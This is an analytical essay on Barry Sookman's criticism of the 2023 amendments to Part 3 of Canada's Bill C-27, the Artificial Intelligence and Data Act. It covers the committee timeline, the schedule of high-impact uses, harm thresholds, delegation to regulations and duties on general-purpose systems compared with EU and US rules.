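# Barry Sookman on the 2023 amendments to Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

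## The bill, the minister's two letters and the complaint that they came too late

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law that Parliament never passed. François-Philippe Champagne, then the federal industry minister, introduced it on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27. The bill's other two acts would have rewritten the privacy rules for businesses and set up a tribunal for privacy cases. AIDA covered AI systems traded across provincial or national borders. Anyone responsible for a "high-impact" system would have had to identify and reduce its risks of harm and biased output, and the minister could have ordered them to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022, *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*). Champagne's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), would have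 run the scheme, with an AI and data commissioner to help the minister enforce it.

The first version of the bill defined its central term, "high-impact system", as a system that met criteria set out in regulations, but no such regulations existed. Regulations are detailed rules that cabinet or a minister makes under an act without a new vote in Parliament. Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023), in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, print the original wording and the later amendments as one running text. Under the original clauses, whoever was responsible for an AI system had to assess whether it was high-impact "in accordance with the regulations". The same condition applied to their duties to set up measures against harm and bias, monitor those measures and report material harm to the minister.

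The bill set maximum fines from the start. A company that broke these duties could be fined up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenues, whichever was greater. The maximum rose to $25 million or 5% for more serious offences, such as knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that caused serious harm. The bill also allowed administrative penalties, which do not require a criminal conviction, and left their amounts to regulations.

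Critics therefore called the bill empty, most famously Barry Sookman, who described AIDA as "nothing but a shell of a law". That is a little harsh, since the bill did define harm and biased output and list the kinds of duty a company would owe. But a business reading it in 2022 could not have told whether the duties applied to its products, or what it would have to do to avoid the fine.

Sookman is senior counsel at McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian business law firm, but he spoke for himself and not for the firm. In his opening remarks, published on his blog as *AIDA* (Sookman, 2023), he gave his field as technology, intellectual property and privacy and mentioned his eight-volume treatise on computer, internet and e-commerce law. He also acts in AI transactions, so he knows regulation mainly from the side of those who have to comply with it, and his objections tend to start from their position.

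### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Bill C-27 passes second reading, the House of Commons vote on a bill's principle, and goes to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU, "the committee") |
| 26 September 2023 | Champagne appears before the committee and names areas where the government would consider amendments |
| 28 September 2023 | The committee orders him to produce the drafts |
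| 3 October 2023 | Champagne sends the October letter, which describes the amendments without their legal text |
| 17 October 2023 | The committee asks for the full text of the privacy amendments and agrees to wait for AIDA's |
| 12 November 2023 | Sookman publishes a blog post on the October letter |
| 28 November 2023 | Sookman testifies; Champagne sends the November text, with the draft amendments and a guide to them |
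| 20 December 2023 | Sookman publishes a second post, on the November text |
| 8 April 2024 | The committee begins clause-by-clause review, the stage at which members vote on amendments |
| June 2024 | The Macdonald-Laurier Institute publishes Sookman's paper on AIDA |
| January 2025 | Parliament prorogues, which ends the session and kills the bill |

### "Too little and too late"

Sookman made the timing complaint in his November post, when nobody outside government had seen a draft of the amendments. He wrote that amendments that arrived during committee study would be "too little and too late". Witnesses who had already come to the committee to discuss AIDA had found that they could not assess it without the wording. He thought there were too many policy questions for the committee's timetable, and that later work on regulations could not make up for a hurried study because by then the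 law's structure could no longer be challenged.

Sookman himself appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 28 November. The official transcript, *Evidence* (2023), opens with a point of order from Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, who asked where the AIDA draft was. Perkins reminded the chair that the committee had added six weeks to its study on the understanding that the government would table the draft before the AIDA hearings began. The chair promised to ask the department. Sookman then spoke about AIDA for five minutes with only the October letter to go on. Later in the session Brian Masse, a New Democrat, asked him how well he had been able to prepare, and wondered whether the committee would have to go back to its earlier witnesses once the text came.

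It came within hours of Sookman speaking on 28 November. Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023), a law firm's bulletin, dates the delivery to later that same day, while Sookman's blog dates the release to the next day.

In answering Masse he also made two predictions. The first was that the committee would get "a couple of weeks" to review something that deserved a year or more. This turned out wrong. A little over four months passed between the November text and the start of clause-by-clause review, though that is still short for a law of this reach. The hearings went on for part of that time. On 20 December Sookman put the committee halfway through its hearings on the bill, which would leave about as many sessions after the text as before it. Later witnesses commented on the actual wording. At the committee's 107th meeting, eight after Sookman's, one witness thought the November amendments were moving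 "in the right direction", in testimony on openparliament.ca.

The second prediction was that the draft was "probably only going to be half of the amendments", with the rest kept back for clause-by-clause review. If this meant the draft would be thin, it was wrong. The draft ran to fourteen motions in its English version and replaced nearly all of the act's core provisions. It added a schedule of seven classes of high-impact use, new duties for general-purpose systems and audit powers for the commissioner. Three weeks later Sookman complained of "many new regulatory requirements never even hinted at" in the original bill.

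But he had explained that by "half" he meant a draft covering only the subjects in the October letter, and he was right about that. In the covering letter that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published with the draft, Champagne matched the amendments to the same five areas he had named in October: high-impact systems, international alignment, duties along the value chain (the successive parties who make, supply and run a system), general-purpose systems, and the commissioner's role. It is impossible to say whether the government was holding anything else for the later stage, because the committee never finished it.

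Two of Sookman's older complaints fell outside the five areas. The first was that AIDA punished offences far more harshly than comparable laws, such as the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act and the Food and Drugs Act, and that a company could face penalties under several statutes for the same conduct. None of the fourteen motions changed the penalty sections, but the amendments strengthened his point. The $10 million or 3% fine applied to breaches of sections 6 to 12, and those sections now held a much longer list of duties.

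The second concerned anonymised data, meaning personal data altered so that it no longer identifies anyone. Section 6 of the original bill required businesses to set up measures, under future regulations, for how they anonymised and used such data. Sookman objected that the privacy act in the same bill already dealt with anonymisation and that the two sets of rules could conflict. In December he listed this among the criticisms that the November text had not addressed. He seems to have been mistaken, because the provision appears to have gone. The largest of the motions replaced everything from the end of the definitions in section 5 through section 12. The new section 6 is about telling people when they are talking to a machine, and nothing in the replacement mentions anonymised data. His worry still had some basis, since the government could have brought similar rules back through its new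 power to regulate the data that goes into AI systems.

### The government's answer

Champagne had a reasonable defence against the complaint about timing. The committee had agreed on 17 October to wait for the AIDA text until its AIDA hearings began, and on 28 November the chair described the privacy part of the study as nearly over, so the minister delivered the text roughly when he had promised to. If witnesses testified on AIDA during the privacy phase, that was partly due to the committee's own scheduling.

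This defence covers only the autumn of 2023. Members of the House had voted for the principle of the bill in April, when its scope was still undefined, and committee hearings could not replace that debate. I think the record supports this part of Sookman's complaint best, though he put more weight on the committee's timetable.

Champagne also argued against delay. "It is pivotal that we pass AIDA now," he wrote. He said that waiting would leave AI systems unregulated "for many more years", and that once the technology had spread through society it would be difficult to change people's expectations or deal with harms already done. He added that investors would avoid a country whose rules were uncertain. Sookman was also concerned about investment but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought the greater danger was a Canadian law out of step with those of larger trading partners, above all the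 United States, whose AI models Canadian firms depended on.

Like Sookman, Kristen Thomasen, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, asked for more time. She appeared beside him for the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, a charity that works for equality in law, and urged the committee to separate AIDA from the bill and revisit it as a whole. In an article that Sookman quoted with approval, Bianca Wylie and a co-author wanted AIDA stopped altogether.

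Sookman and Thomasen agreed only on procedure. Thomasen wanted a law based on human rights, with a wider definition of harm that included harm to groups as well as individuals. She would also have dropped the "high-impact" threshold so that regulations could cover more systems, while Sookman wanted a threshold that covered fewer. Anyone running a new consultation would have had to choose between these positions, which might well have taken longer than either witness allowed.

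### Splitting the bill

Sookman wanted the committee to take AIDA out of Bill C-27, during clause-by-clause review or by some other procedure. ISED would then hold a full public consultation on which AI systems need regulating and how, after which the government would introduce a new bill. In case the committee insisted on going ahead with AIDA, he also proposed several changes, including a requirement that both Houses of Parliament approve the most important regulations.

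Sookman argued that splitting off AIDA need not take any extra time. The government had suggested in a companion document that the act's regulations would not be in place until some point in 2025, and since the act could do little without them, there were two years to spare. In his November post he wrote that the split "would not necessarily delay" a new law. Before the committee he dropped the qualification and said, "We won't lose any time".

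The stronger version is unconvincing, because those two years were for writing regulations once Parliament had passed the act. Under Sookman's plan, the same two years would have had to cover a national consultation, the drafting of a new bill and its passage through both Houses, and the regulations would still have had to follow. Officials could have done some of this work in parallel, but Bill C-27 had taken ten months just to get from introduction to the end of second reading. His plan might have produced a better law, but that law would almost certainly have come later.

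By the following summer, Sookman had stopped promising speed. In June 2024 the Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2024), an Ottawa think tank on whose advisory council he sits, published his paper *Pulling the Plug on Federal AI Laws*. Most of it repeats the December post, often word for word. It still describes the final text of the European Union's AI law as unavailable, although a few pages earlier it quotes that law's final definition of a general-purpose model. Sookman also repeats that the committee must assess the amendments "in a very short period", but the committee had already had them for half a year.

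The new material is mostly about strategy. In 2023 Sookman had asked the government to consult and then legislate. Now he advised it to "wait and see" and to follow the United States, the United Kingdom and other large partners. He cited a commitment by the G7 governments to keep their approaches to AI interoperable, or able to work alongside one another. He argued that Canada could not honour this commitment by settling its own framework while most of the others were still deciding on theirs. The argument has some force, although the G7 statement he quotes also accepts that members' policies may differ. He also warned that a failure of AI policy could reduce Canada to "third-world-nation status", but he offers no estimate to support this claim.

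The committee did not split the bill. It had started clause-by-clause review on 8 April 2024, with much to review before it reached AIDA, because the new privacy act was in clause 2 of 40 and AIDA was in clause 39. The review was still unfinished when Parliament prorogued in January 2025, more than thirteen months after the November text arrived, and all three acts died. The federal government's "AI for All" strategy of June 2026 did not revive AIDA.

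Champagne's prediction came true, but for a different reason than he gave. The government kept AIDA in the bill rather than pausing to study it, and AI systems still went without the law he wanted because the bill died when Parliament was prorogued. Sookman's plan would probably have failed too, since a new bill would have had to get through a consultation and both Houses before the same prorogation. It might not have saved the privacy acts either, because the committee took those first and still had not finished the bill after nine months. The outcome was closest to Sookman's June 2024 advice to wait.

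## The list of high-impact uses and whether it cured the vagueness

Champagne responded to the charge that AIDA was an empty shell mainly by proposing a list of high-impact uses. Under the November text, a system was high-impact if one could reasonably conclude that at least one of its intended uses fell within one of seven classes in a schedule to the act. ISED gave its reasons for each class in Annex B, the guide that came with the draft.

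| Class | Uses | The government's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment | Decisions on recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion, training, transfer or dismissal | Systems that learn from past decisions can repeat past discrimination |
| 2. Services | Deciding whether an individual gets a service, of what type, at what cost or in what order | A history of practices such as redlining, the denial of services to certain neighbourhoods |
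| 3. Biometrics | Identifying people, or assessing their behaviour or state of mind, except for identity checks with consent | Racial and gender bias, and psychological harm from unproven inferences |
| 4. Online content | Moderating or ranking content on platforms, including search engines and social media | Influence over what people see and can express |
| 5. Health care and emergency services | All uses except those of medical devices under the Food and Drugs Act | Risks to health and safety, and discrimination |
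| 6. Courts and tribunals | Use by a court or administrative body in deciding about an individual before it | Effects on freedom, rights and access to justice |
| 7. Policing | Helping peace officers to enforce the law | Effects on human rights |

A system is high-impact if even one of its intended uses is on the list, so software sold for twenty purposes qualifies if one of them is ranking job applicants. A disclaimer in the small print would probably not help a firm that markets its product to recruiters, because the test is what one could reasonably conclude about the intended use. The definition does not specify whether the maker's or the customer's intention counts, which could matter when a customer finds a use the maker never planned.

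Sookman liked some of the subjects on the list but objected to the drafting. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that he was "very pleased" that the October letter, which had the same seven classes, covered courts, criminal investigations and services. Five of the seven classes cover uses "in matters relating to" their subject, which includes much more than the final decision. In his December post, Sookman pointed out that the employment class could include CV screening, job matching and performance analysis, and so almost any AI tool an employer might use.

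Sookman concluded that nobody could tell from the draft what the government meant to regulate. This is hard to accept for employment, since a firm selling CV-screening software could not have known in 2022 whether AIDA applied to it, but could after November 2023. The employment class is broad but not especially vague. In November, Sookman also could not tell whether the classes covered the public sector. Annex B clarified that AIDA would not regulate government bodies themselves, but would apply to commercial systems sold to police, courts or health authorities.

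### Harm without a minimum

The definition of a high-impact system does not mention harm. AIDA defined harm elsewhere as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. Austin and colleagues mark no change to that wording in their running text of the amendments.

Sookman objected that a system could be classed as high-impact even if it posed no risk of harm. He added that requiring a risk of harm would not be enough, because AIDA defined harm so broadly that the slightest injury would qualify, potentially including "hurt feelings". Parliament would have had to rewrite the definitions of both "high-impact system" and "harm" to get the law he wanted.

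Sookman's model was the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act, which, as he quoted it in November, defines a danger to health or safety as an "unreasonable hazard" that one may reasonably expect to cause death or an adverse effect on health. The comparison helps him less than he suggested, because that act covers consumer products in general and requires businesses to keep records on them whether or not they are dangerous. It uses the danger test to decide which products nobody may sell. AIDA's duties were graded in a similar way, since an operator had to shut a system down only over serious harm.

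The European Union's AI law gives Sookman better support, because it shows that a legislature can have both a list and a threshold. He quoted a draft that defined "significant risk" by severity, intensity, probability and duration. The version adopted in 2024 lets a provider show that a listed system poses no significant risk, unless it profiles individuals.

A significant-risk threshold is hard to apply to discrimination. ISED put employment and services on the list to extend the protections of the Canadian Human Rights Act to AI, and it warned of "pervasive but hidden effects" on marginalised groups. A biased hiring tool may deny each applicant only one interview, and neither the applicant nor the employer might notice. Under a threshold, the employer would have to assess the tool to find out whether it was risky enough for the law to require an assessment. Sookman had welcomed the government's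 plan to stop making companies classify their own systems, but a significant-risk test would have brought much of that work back.

Other witnesses thought that AIDA's definition of harm was already too narrow. On 5 December 2023 one of them told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) that the definition was so "siloed and individualized" that it left the legislation "effectively toothless". Thomasen had similarly asked for a definition that included harm to groups. A higher minimum would have worsened the problem they both described.

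In a statement to the same committee, *AI Regulation in Canada*, Sookman (2026) still advised regulating only "truly high risks to the public", and regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology. AIDA's schedule did list uses, so it was closer to his position on that point than his criticism suggests. For the most advanced models, he cited a definition of catastrophic risk that starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. He did not propose this threshold, which no hiring tool would reach, for ordinary systems.

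### A customer-service queue

The services class shows most clearly what the missing threshold would have meant in practice. Suppose an online furniture shop that sells across Canada uses an AI tool to read each customer's message, predict how urgent the problem is and reorder the help desk's queue so that the most urgent are answered first.

The tool makes inferences from a model, so it is an AI system under the act. If the help desk answered messages in order of arrival, there would be no inference and so no AI system. The tool is also high-impact, because its intended use is to set the order in which individuals receive a service, which matches the third part of the services class almost word for word. This classification doesn't depend on the worst harm the tool could do, which in most cases is a long wait for a reply.

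The European draft that Sookman quoted probably would not have covered this tool. It applied to access to "essential private services and public services and benefits", and its provision on setting priorities concerned the dispatch of firefighters and medical aid. AIDA's class had no qualifier like "essential", so Sookman read it as covering everything from insurance and banking to consumer and online services of every kind. An industry submission from March 2024, catalogued as *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024), also objected to the term "services" and to the whole definition of high-impact.

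The government had anticipated the complaint. In Annex B, ISED accepted that risk would vary within a class and wrote that a low-risk use "would require correspondingly minimal mitigation effort". Section 37.1 of the draft would also have let regulations "distinguish among different categories" of AI systems, so cabinet could have written lighter rules for a shop's help desk than for a hospital's emergency ward.

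Sookman replied that Annex B was helpful but had "no legal effect". He was right, because Parliament would have voted on the motions in Annex A, not on Annex B. A court might have consulted Annex B as evidence of the government's intent, but it could hardly have used it to write an exemption into the services class. Section 37.1 would have been law, but it only provided that regulations "may" distinguish, so Cabinet could have complied by treating every system alike.

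The draft itself provided some proportionality. A company had to take measures against the risks its system posed, so a shop with few risks would have had little to mitigate. A company also had to consider the size of its business and the risks involved when it wrote its internal accountability rules. But the shop and its supplier would still have needed an impact assessment, tests, records, an operating manual and a public description of the system. The government's promise of minimal effort was believable for mitigation but much less so for paperwork, unless the regulations reduced the paperwork.

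The furniture shop may still belong on the list. If its tool learned that customers from certain postal codes spend less, it might always put them at the back of the queue. This would be a mild form of redlining, and the customers would have no way to find out. Adding the word "essential" would have exempted this tool along with thousands of harmless ones.

### Content moderation and the courts

Sookman called misinformation on digital platforms one of the greatest risks to society and democracy. But he objected to covering content moderation in AIDA, because rules on moderation affect freedom of speech and he thought Parliament should settle them openly in a separate law. The EU had done so in its Digital Services Act of 2022 and Britain in its Online Safety Act of 2023, both after long public argument. Canada's government had also announced an online harms bill, and Sookman wondered whether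 AIDA's content moderation class was an "obscure attempt" to reach the same goal by regulation.

ISED's stated concern was narrower than that, covering systems that misjudge the language of minority groups or treat people describing violence they have suffered like people who promote it. These faults in the software would need fixing whatever content a platform had to remove. An online harms law could have set the rules for removal while AIDA dealt with whether the software worked equally well for everyone. But the schedule did not limit the class to such faults, and the act let cabinet prescribe further measures for any listed system. Sookman's objection is stronger here than for most of the other classes, because a government's account of its own intentions is weak protection for speech.

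Sookman borrowed his criticism of the class covering courts from Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. He reports that she found the class confusing because it labels "the context rather than the tools" as high-impact, and that she suggested it should cover tools that determine "the rights, entitlements or status of individuals".

A legal research program might be high-impact when a judge uses it to reach a decision but not when a lawyer uses the same program to prepare the case, so its seller would have to work out whether courts were among its intended customers. Scassa's wording would have focused on what a tool decides. It might also have covered some systems outside the courtroom, such as one that determines who qualifies for a benefit, so it would have been clearer without necessarily being narrower. The courts example is the best one Sookman gave of vagueness,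 as opposed to breadth.

### How cabinet could have changed the list

The seven classes were only a starting point. Under section 36.1, cabinet could add, vary or delete a class or subclass by regulation, after taking four factors into account:

- the risk of adverse impacts on the economy, on society and on individuals, including their health, safety and rights under international treaties
- the severity and extent of those impacts
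- the social and economic circumstances of the people who might experience them
- whether another federal or provincial act already regulated the uses adequately

This partly changed Sookman's mind. In his November post he complained that the government offered "no criteria" for future additions, and he repeated the point before the committee. In December he called the factors "a significant improvement to the Bill".

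He still had several objections, the best of which was that the factors were not conditions. Cabinet had to consider whether another law already regulated a class of uses adequately, but it could find that one did and add the class anyway. In Annex B, the government said this factor had the same intent as section 93(4) of the Canadian Environmental Protection Act. That section is much stricter, because it forbids cabinet to regulate an aspect of a substance that, in cabinet's opinion, another federal act already controls adequately. The government could have used the same wording in AIDA, and its comparison supports Sookman's objection.

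He also noticed that cabinet did not have to consider the effect of a new class on trade or innovation, or whether Canada's trading partners had similar rules. The first factor mentions the economy, but it covers damage that AI systems might do, not the cost of regulating them.

Sookman's complaint that the factors did not apply to the initial list is weaker. The factors were meant to restrain cabinet, and Parliament would have voted on the first seven classes. Any member who thought the services class too wide could have moved to narrow it. He had a stronger case when he said that nothing guided what cabinet would then require within those classes.

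Section 36.1 also partly met one of his November requests, that regulations be able to remove systems from the list. Cabinet could have removed retail help desks from the services class, but it could not have exempted a single product.

The government argued that cabinet should be able to change the list because AI and its uses were still evolving. ISED noted that the Transportation of Dangerous Goods Act and the Hazardous Products Act work in the same way. AIDA's own history partly supports this argument. ChatGPT appeared five months after the bill, and the government took another year to produce amendments that dealt with it. But those amendments added new sections on general-purpose systems, which cabinet could not have done by changing the schedule. The schedule lists uses in areas such as employment and policing, where new functions don't appear every year, so the need for speed better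 justifies flexibility in technical requirements than in the list.

Some critics accepted the need for flexibility but objected to the method. Sookman quoted Andrew Clement, who wrote for a Canadian think tank that an agile approach was "worth considering" if it came with far more public engagement. Scassa, who also sat on the federal government's AI advisory council, told the news outlet The Logic that the changes under consideration left the bill's overall structure "baked into the legislation".

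### What Parliament would have decided

Sookman's broadest claim in December was that regulations would establish "all of the key obligations". The section on releasing a high-impact system is a fair test of this claim, and six of its eight requirements refer directly to regulations. For example, a company would have had to assess the system's possible impacts "in accordance with the regulations" and build in any human oversight features the regulations prescribed. A seventh requirement, on machine learning models, depends on regulations through another section. The eighth, a duty to test the measures against harm and bias, does not itself depend on regulations, but regulations would have shaped those measures.

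So "all" is a slight exaggeration. The draft named the duties and left most of their content to cabinet. A few were complete enough to follow without further rules, such as the operator's duty to stop a system that had caused serious harm until better safeguards were in place. But one of the eight requirements was that the company had taken "all measures prescribed by regulation". It didn't specify what those measures would concern, so cabinet could have used it to create duties that Parliament had never discussed. A business reading the November text would have known that it needed an impact assessment, but not what the assessment had to contain or what else the regulations might require.

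Sookman argued that leaving so much to regulation violated parliamentary sovereignty, the principle that Parliament is the supreme lawmaker. In his opening remarks to the committee, he called AIDA "an affront to Parliamentary sovereignty" and asked whether quantum computing, blockchain and the climate crisis would be next for "fiat by regulation". This is overstated as constitutional law, because Parliament may delegate its rule-making power and take it back, and federal acts routinely delegate it. He was describing a failure of accountability, in which members would pass a law without knowing its effects and then have no vote on the rules that produced them. The November text reduced the problem by letting members vote on seven classes of high-impact uses and a set of named duties, but not on anything that came later.

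Sookman found his remedy in a British private member's bill, which had just reached the House of Lords when he described it in *UK AI Regulation Bill* (2023). Ministers could make regulations under the bill, but both Houses had to approve the most important ones, and either House could annul the rest. Under the bill's principles, regulation should deliver safety, transparency, fairness and accountability, and businesses should test their AI thoroughly and obey existing law. AI should comply with equality law, and burdens should be proportionate to benefits, taking the country's competitiveness into account. Sookman did not endorse the whole bill, but he told the committee that the approval procedure was "a brilliant approach".

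The approval procedure would have answered Sookman's main complaint. In a minority Parliament like the one at the time, the opposition could have blocked a regulation it disliked. Under a majority government the vote would have been a weaker check, although ministers would still have had to defend their rules in public. Sookman did not specify which of AIDA's many regulations would count as the most important, and that choice would have determined how much the procedure slowed the government down.

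The guiding principles would have done less than he hoped. Under the British bill, the new AI regulator only had to "have regard to" them, a duty about as weak as the one to take factors into account that he criticised in section 36.1. As he noted, ministers could also amend the principles by regulation. And the furniture shop could not have worked out what to do about its queue from a word like "fairness".

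Elizabeth Denham, a former British information commissioner who testified beside Sookman, had not studied the bill. She told the committee that the British government preferred to support existing regulators and to "wait and see". The bill had its third reading in the Lords on 10 May 2024 but never became law, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2023). Its sponsor, Lord Holmes of Richmond, reintroduced it in March 2025, but by July 2026 it had not moved past its first reading, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025). So neither Britain nor Canada has tried the procedure that Sookman recommended for AI.

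## The duties on general-purpose systems

The schedule of high-impact uses classified AI systems by their makers' intended use. That works badly for a product like ChatGPT, whose users decide what to do with it, so the November text put such products in a separate category. It defined a general-purpose system as an AI system designed for use, or "designed to be adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes", including some "not contemplated during the system's development". The definition has no minimum size, number of users or level of risk. Fasken called the definition broad in its bulletin on the amendments.

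A system could be both general-purpose and high-impact, and a company that intended a high-impact use of its general-purpose product would have had to meet both sets of duties. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada expected many companies to block such uses.

### From first release to serious incident

Section 7 applied to whoever first made a general-purpose system available across a provincial or national border. Before release, that company had to ensure that the following were in place:

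1. measures on the data used in development, as regulations required
2. an assessment of the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use
3. measures to assess and mitigate the resulting risks of harm or biased output
4. tests of whether the mitigation worked
5. the features for human oversight that regulations prescribed
6. a plain-language description of the system's capabilities, limitations and risks
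7. for systems that generate text, images, audio or video, best efforts to let the public identify the output as AI-generated, plus any labelling measures in regulations
8. any other measures in regulations
9. an assessment by a qualified third party of whether the company had done all of the above

Some of these duties were already familiar to Canadian developers. Hemmadi (2023), in *Champagne seeks to bring generative tools, social media algorithms into proposed AI law*, reported that the amendments would make compulsory some of the main commitments in the government's voluntary code for generative AI, released that September.

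The second duty was awkward because it required a company to foresee how its product would be used, when the definition of these products partly rested on uses nobody had foreseen. ISED acknowledged that users were encouraged to find new and unexpected uses for these systems, and it relied on the duties of operators to deal with whatever the first assessment missed.

The ninth duty, to use an outside assessor, is odder because high-impact systems had no equivalent. A company could have sold facial recognition software to the police based on its own assessment, but it would have needed an outside assessor for a general-purpose writing assistant. In Annex B, ISED did not explain the difference.

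Section 8 required anyone who made a general-purpose system available to give users the plain-language description, or to publish it online if the system was open to the public. Under section 8.1, a changed system counted as a new one if, for example, the change could create different risks, weaken the mitigation measures or make the description inaccurate. The company then had to meet the requirements of section 7 again, including the outside assessment. An update that added a new capability would probably have made the system count as new, and AI companies release such updates several times a year. Sookman mentioned this rule only in an endnote, although it supports his case better than some of the arguments in his main text.

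Section 8.2 required whoever ran the system to identify and mitigate risks, test their measures, have people oversee the system and keep records. If operators had reason to believe that nobody had met the section 7 requirements, they had to meet those too.

An operator had to investigate if it had reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm or a failure of its safeguards against serious harm. It had to shut the system down only if the investigation confirmed the suspicion, and it then had to report to the commissioner, keep the system off until better safeguards were in place and give notice when it restarted. The section set no deadline for the investigation, so unless regulations supplied one, an operator could have kept a chatbot running while it investigated whether the chatbot had contributed to a death.

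### One list for every system

Sookman's main objection was that the same duties applied to everything from translation and summarising tools to the most capable models. In his December post, he wrote that the draft did not distinguish between systems with little or no risk, limited risk and systemic risk. He expected this to slow innovation and keep some models out of Canada. He argued that large companies such as Google and OpenAI could probably find the staff to comply, but a start-up with a low-risk product would have to take the money from research and development. He gave no cost estimates, though record-keeping and an outside assessment do tend to burden a small firm more.

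Sookman listed sixteen kinds of system that the definition would probably catch, but some don't fit. The definition requires a system to have many purposes and work in many fields. A fitness app works in one field, and an online shop's recommendation tool has one purpose however many products the shop sells.

Translation software is a harder case because doctors, diplomats and exporters all use it, but it performs a single task. The draft did not define whether "purposes" meant the software's task or its customers' uses. Sookman assumed the wider reading without arguing for it. A cautious company might well have done the same when facing a fine of 3% of its global revenues.

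### The European and American thresholds

Sookman contrasted this single list with the European Union's AI Act, which has two tiers for general-purpose models. He relied on reports of a political agreement, but the outline he described became law in 2024. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier, for models with "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Sookman thought the threshold was meant to cover the most advanced models at the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

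The Act sets no numerical threshold for the lower tier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative threshold of 10^23 training operations for models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. A model above that threshold still falls outside the tier if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech. Sookman lists speech recognition among the systems that AIDA would have covered.

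| | AIDA, November text | EU, general-purpose model | EU, model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Designed for many fields and purposes | Capable of a wide range of distinct tasks; indicative line of 10^23 operations | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Documentation | Description for users; records | Technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Same as for other general-purpose models |
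| Risk | Assess and mitigate harm and bias from any foreseeable use | No general duty | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Serious incidents | Investigate; if confirmed, stop and report | No general duty | Report |
| Copyright | No specific duty | Copyright policy; public summary of training content | Same as for other general-purpose models |

A small model shows how far apart the two laws were. A common estimate of training compute multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, this gives:

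6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations

This is about 1/120 of the EU's upper threshold and slightly below the lower one, so probably none of the EU duties in the table would apply to the model, although the Commission allows for exceptions. But if a Canadian company had built an assistant for writing, coding and research on this model and sold it across the country, everything in section 7 would have applied to the assistant.

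The comparison is a little unfair to AIDA. The EU's tiers apply to models, while section 7 applied to finished systems, for which the EU has separate rules, such as those on labelling. Sookman used "model" and "system" almost interchangeably. The lower tier also covers more models than the example suggests. With 15 trillion training tokens instead of 2 trillion, the same model would take 6.3 × 10^23 operations and probably fall into that tier. By the summer of 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lower threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Still, the EU requires documentation and copyright measures for most of those models, whereas AIDA would have required a full risk assessment for a general-purpose product built on any of them.

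Sookman added that the EU, unlike AIDA, exempts free and open-source models from most of these obligations. He is right about the difference, but the exemption is narrower than he suggested. It covers the documentation duties, under certain conditions, but not the copyright duties, and models with systemic risk don't qualify for it.

For his American comparison, he used the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order paid special attention to "dual-use foundation models". This term covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The model in the example would have been too small to qualify.

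President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the same month that prorogation ended AIDA. The contrast therefore no longer describes American policy, though the revocation strengthens Sookman's broader warning that Canada might regulate more heavily than its largest trading partner. It also shows the risk of using American policy as a benchmark, because if Parliament had copied the order's definition, it would have matched a rule that lasted less than fifteen months.

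The contrast with Europe has held up better. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

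The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The rules on high-risk uses, which correspond roughly to AIDA's schedule, will not apply until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

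The upper threshold has quickly become outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. The Commission can change the threshold but had not committed to doing so, despite requests from experts and EU governments.

### Tiers by regulation

The Canadian government could cite this as a reason to keep such numbers out of the act, but its own defence of section 7 was mainly about scale. ISED wrote that general-purpose systems posed risks to society as a whole "due to the scale at which they operate", and gave the example of undetectable synthetic content that spreads disinformation. This is a good reason to regulate ChatGPT but a poor one to put the same duties on an assistant with three hundred customers, and the definition did not distinguish between them.

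ISED also answered that regulations under section 37.1 could treat types of general-purpose system differently. Cabinet could have met much of Sookman's objection by using this power to write demanding rules on data and oversight for the most capable systems and short ones for the rest.

Regulations could not have removed every burden, because the act itself required the tests, the plain-language description and the best efforts at labelling. Cabinet could have decided how the third-party assessment worked and who was qualified to do it. But the draft gave it no clear power to waive the assessment, so even a company in the lightest Canadian tier would have had to hire an assessor.

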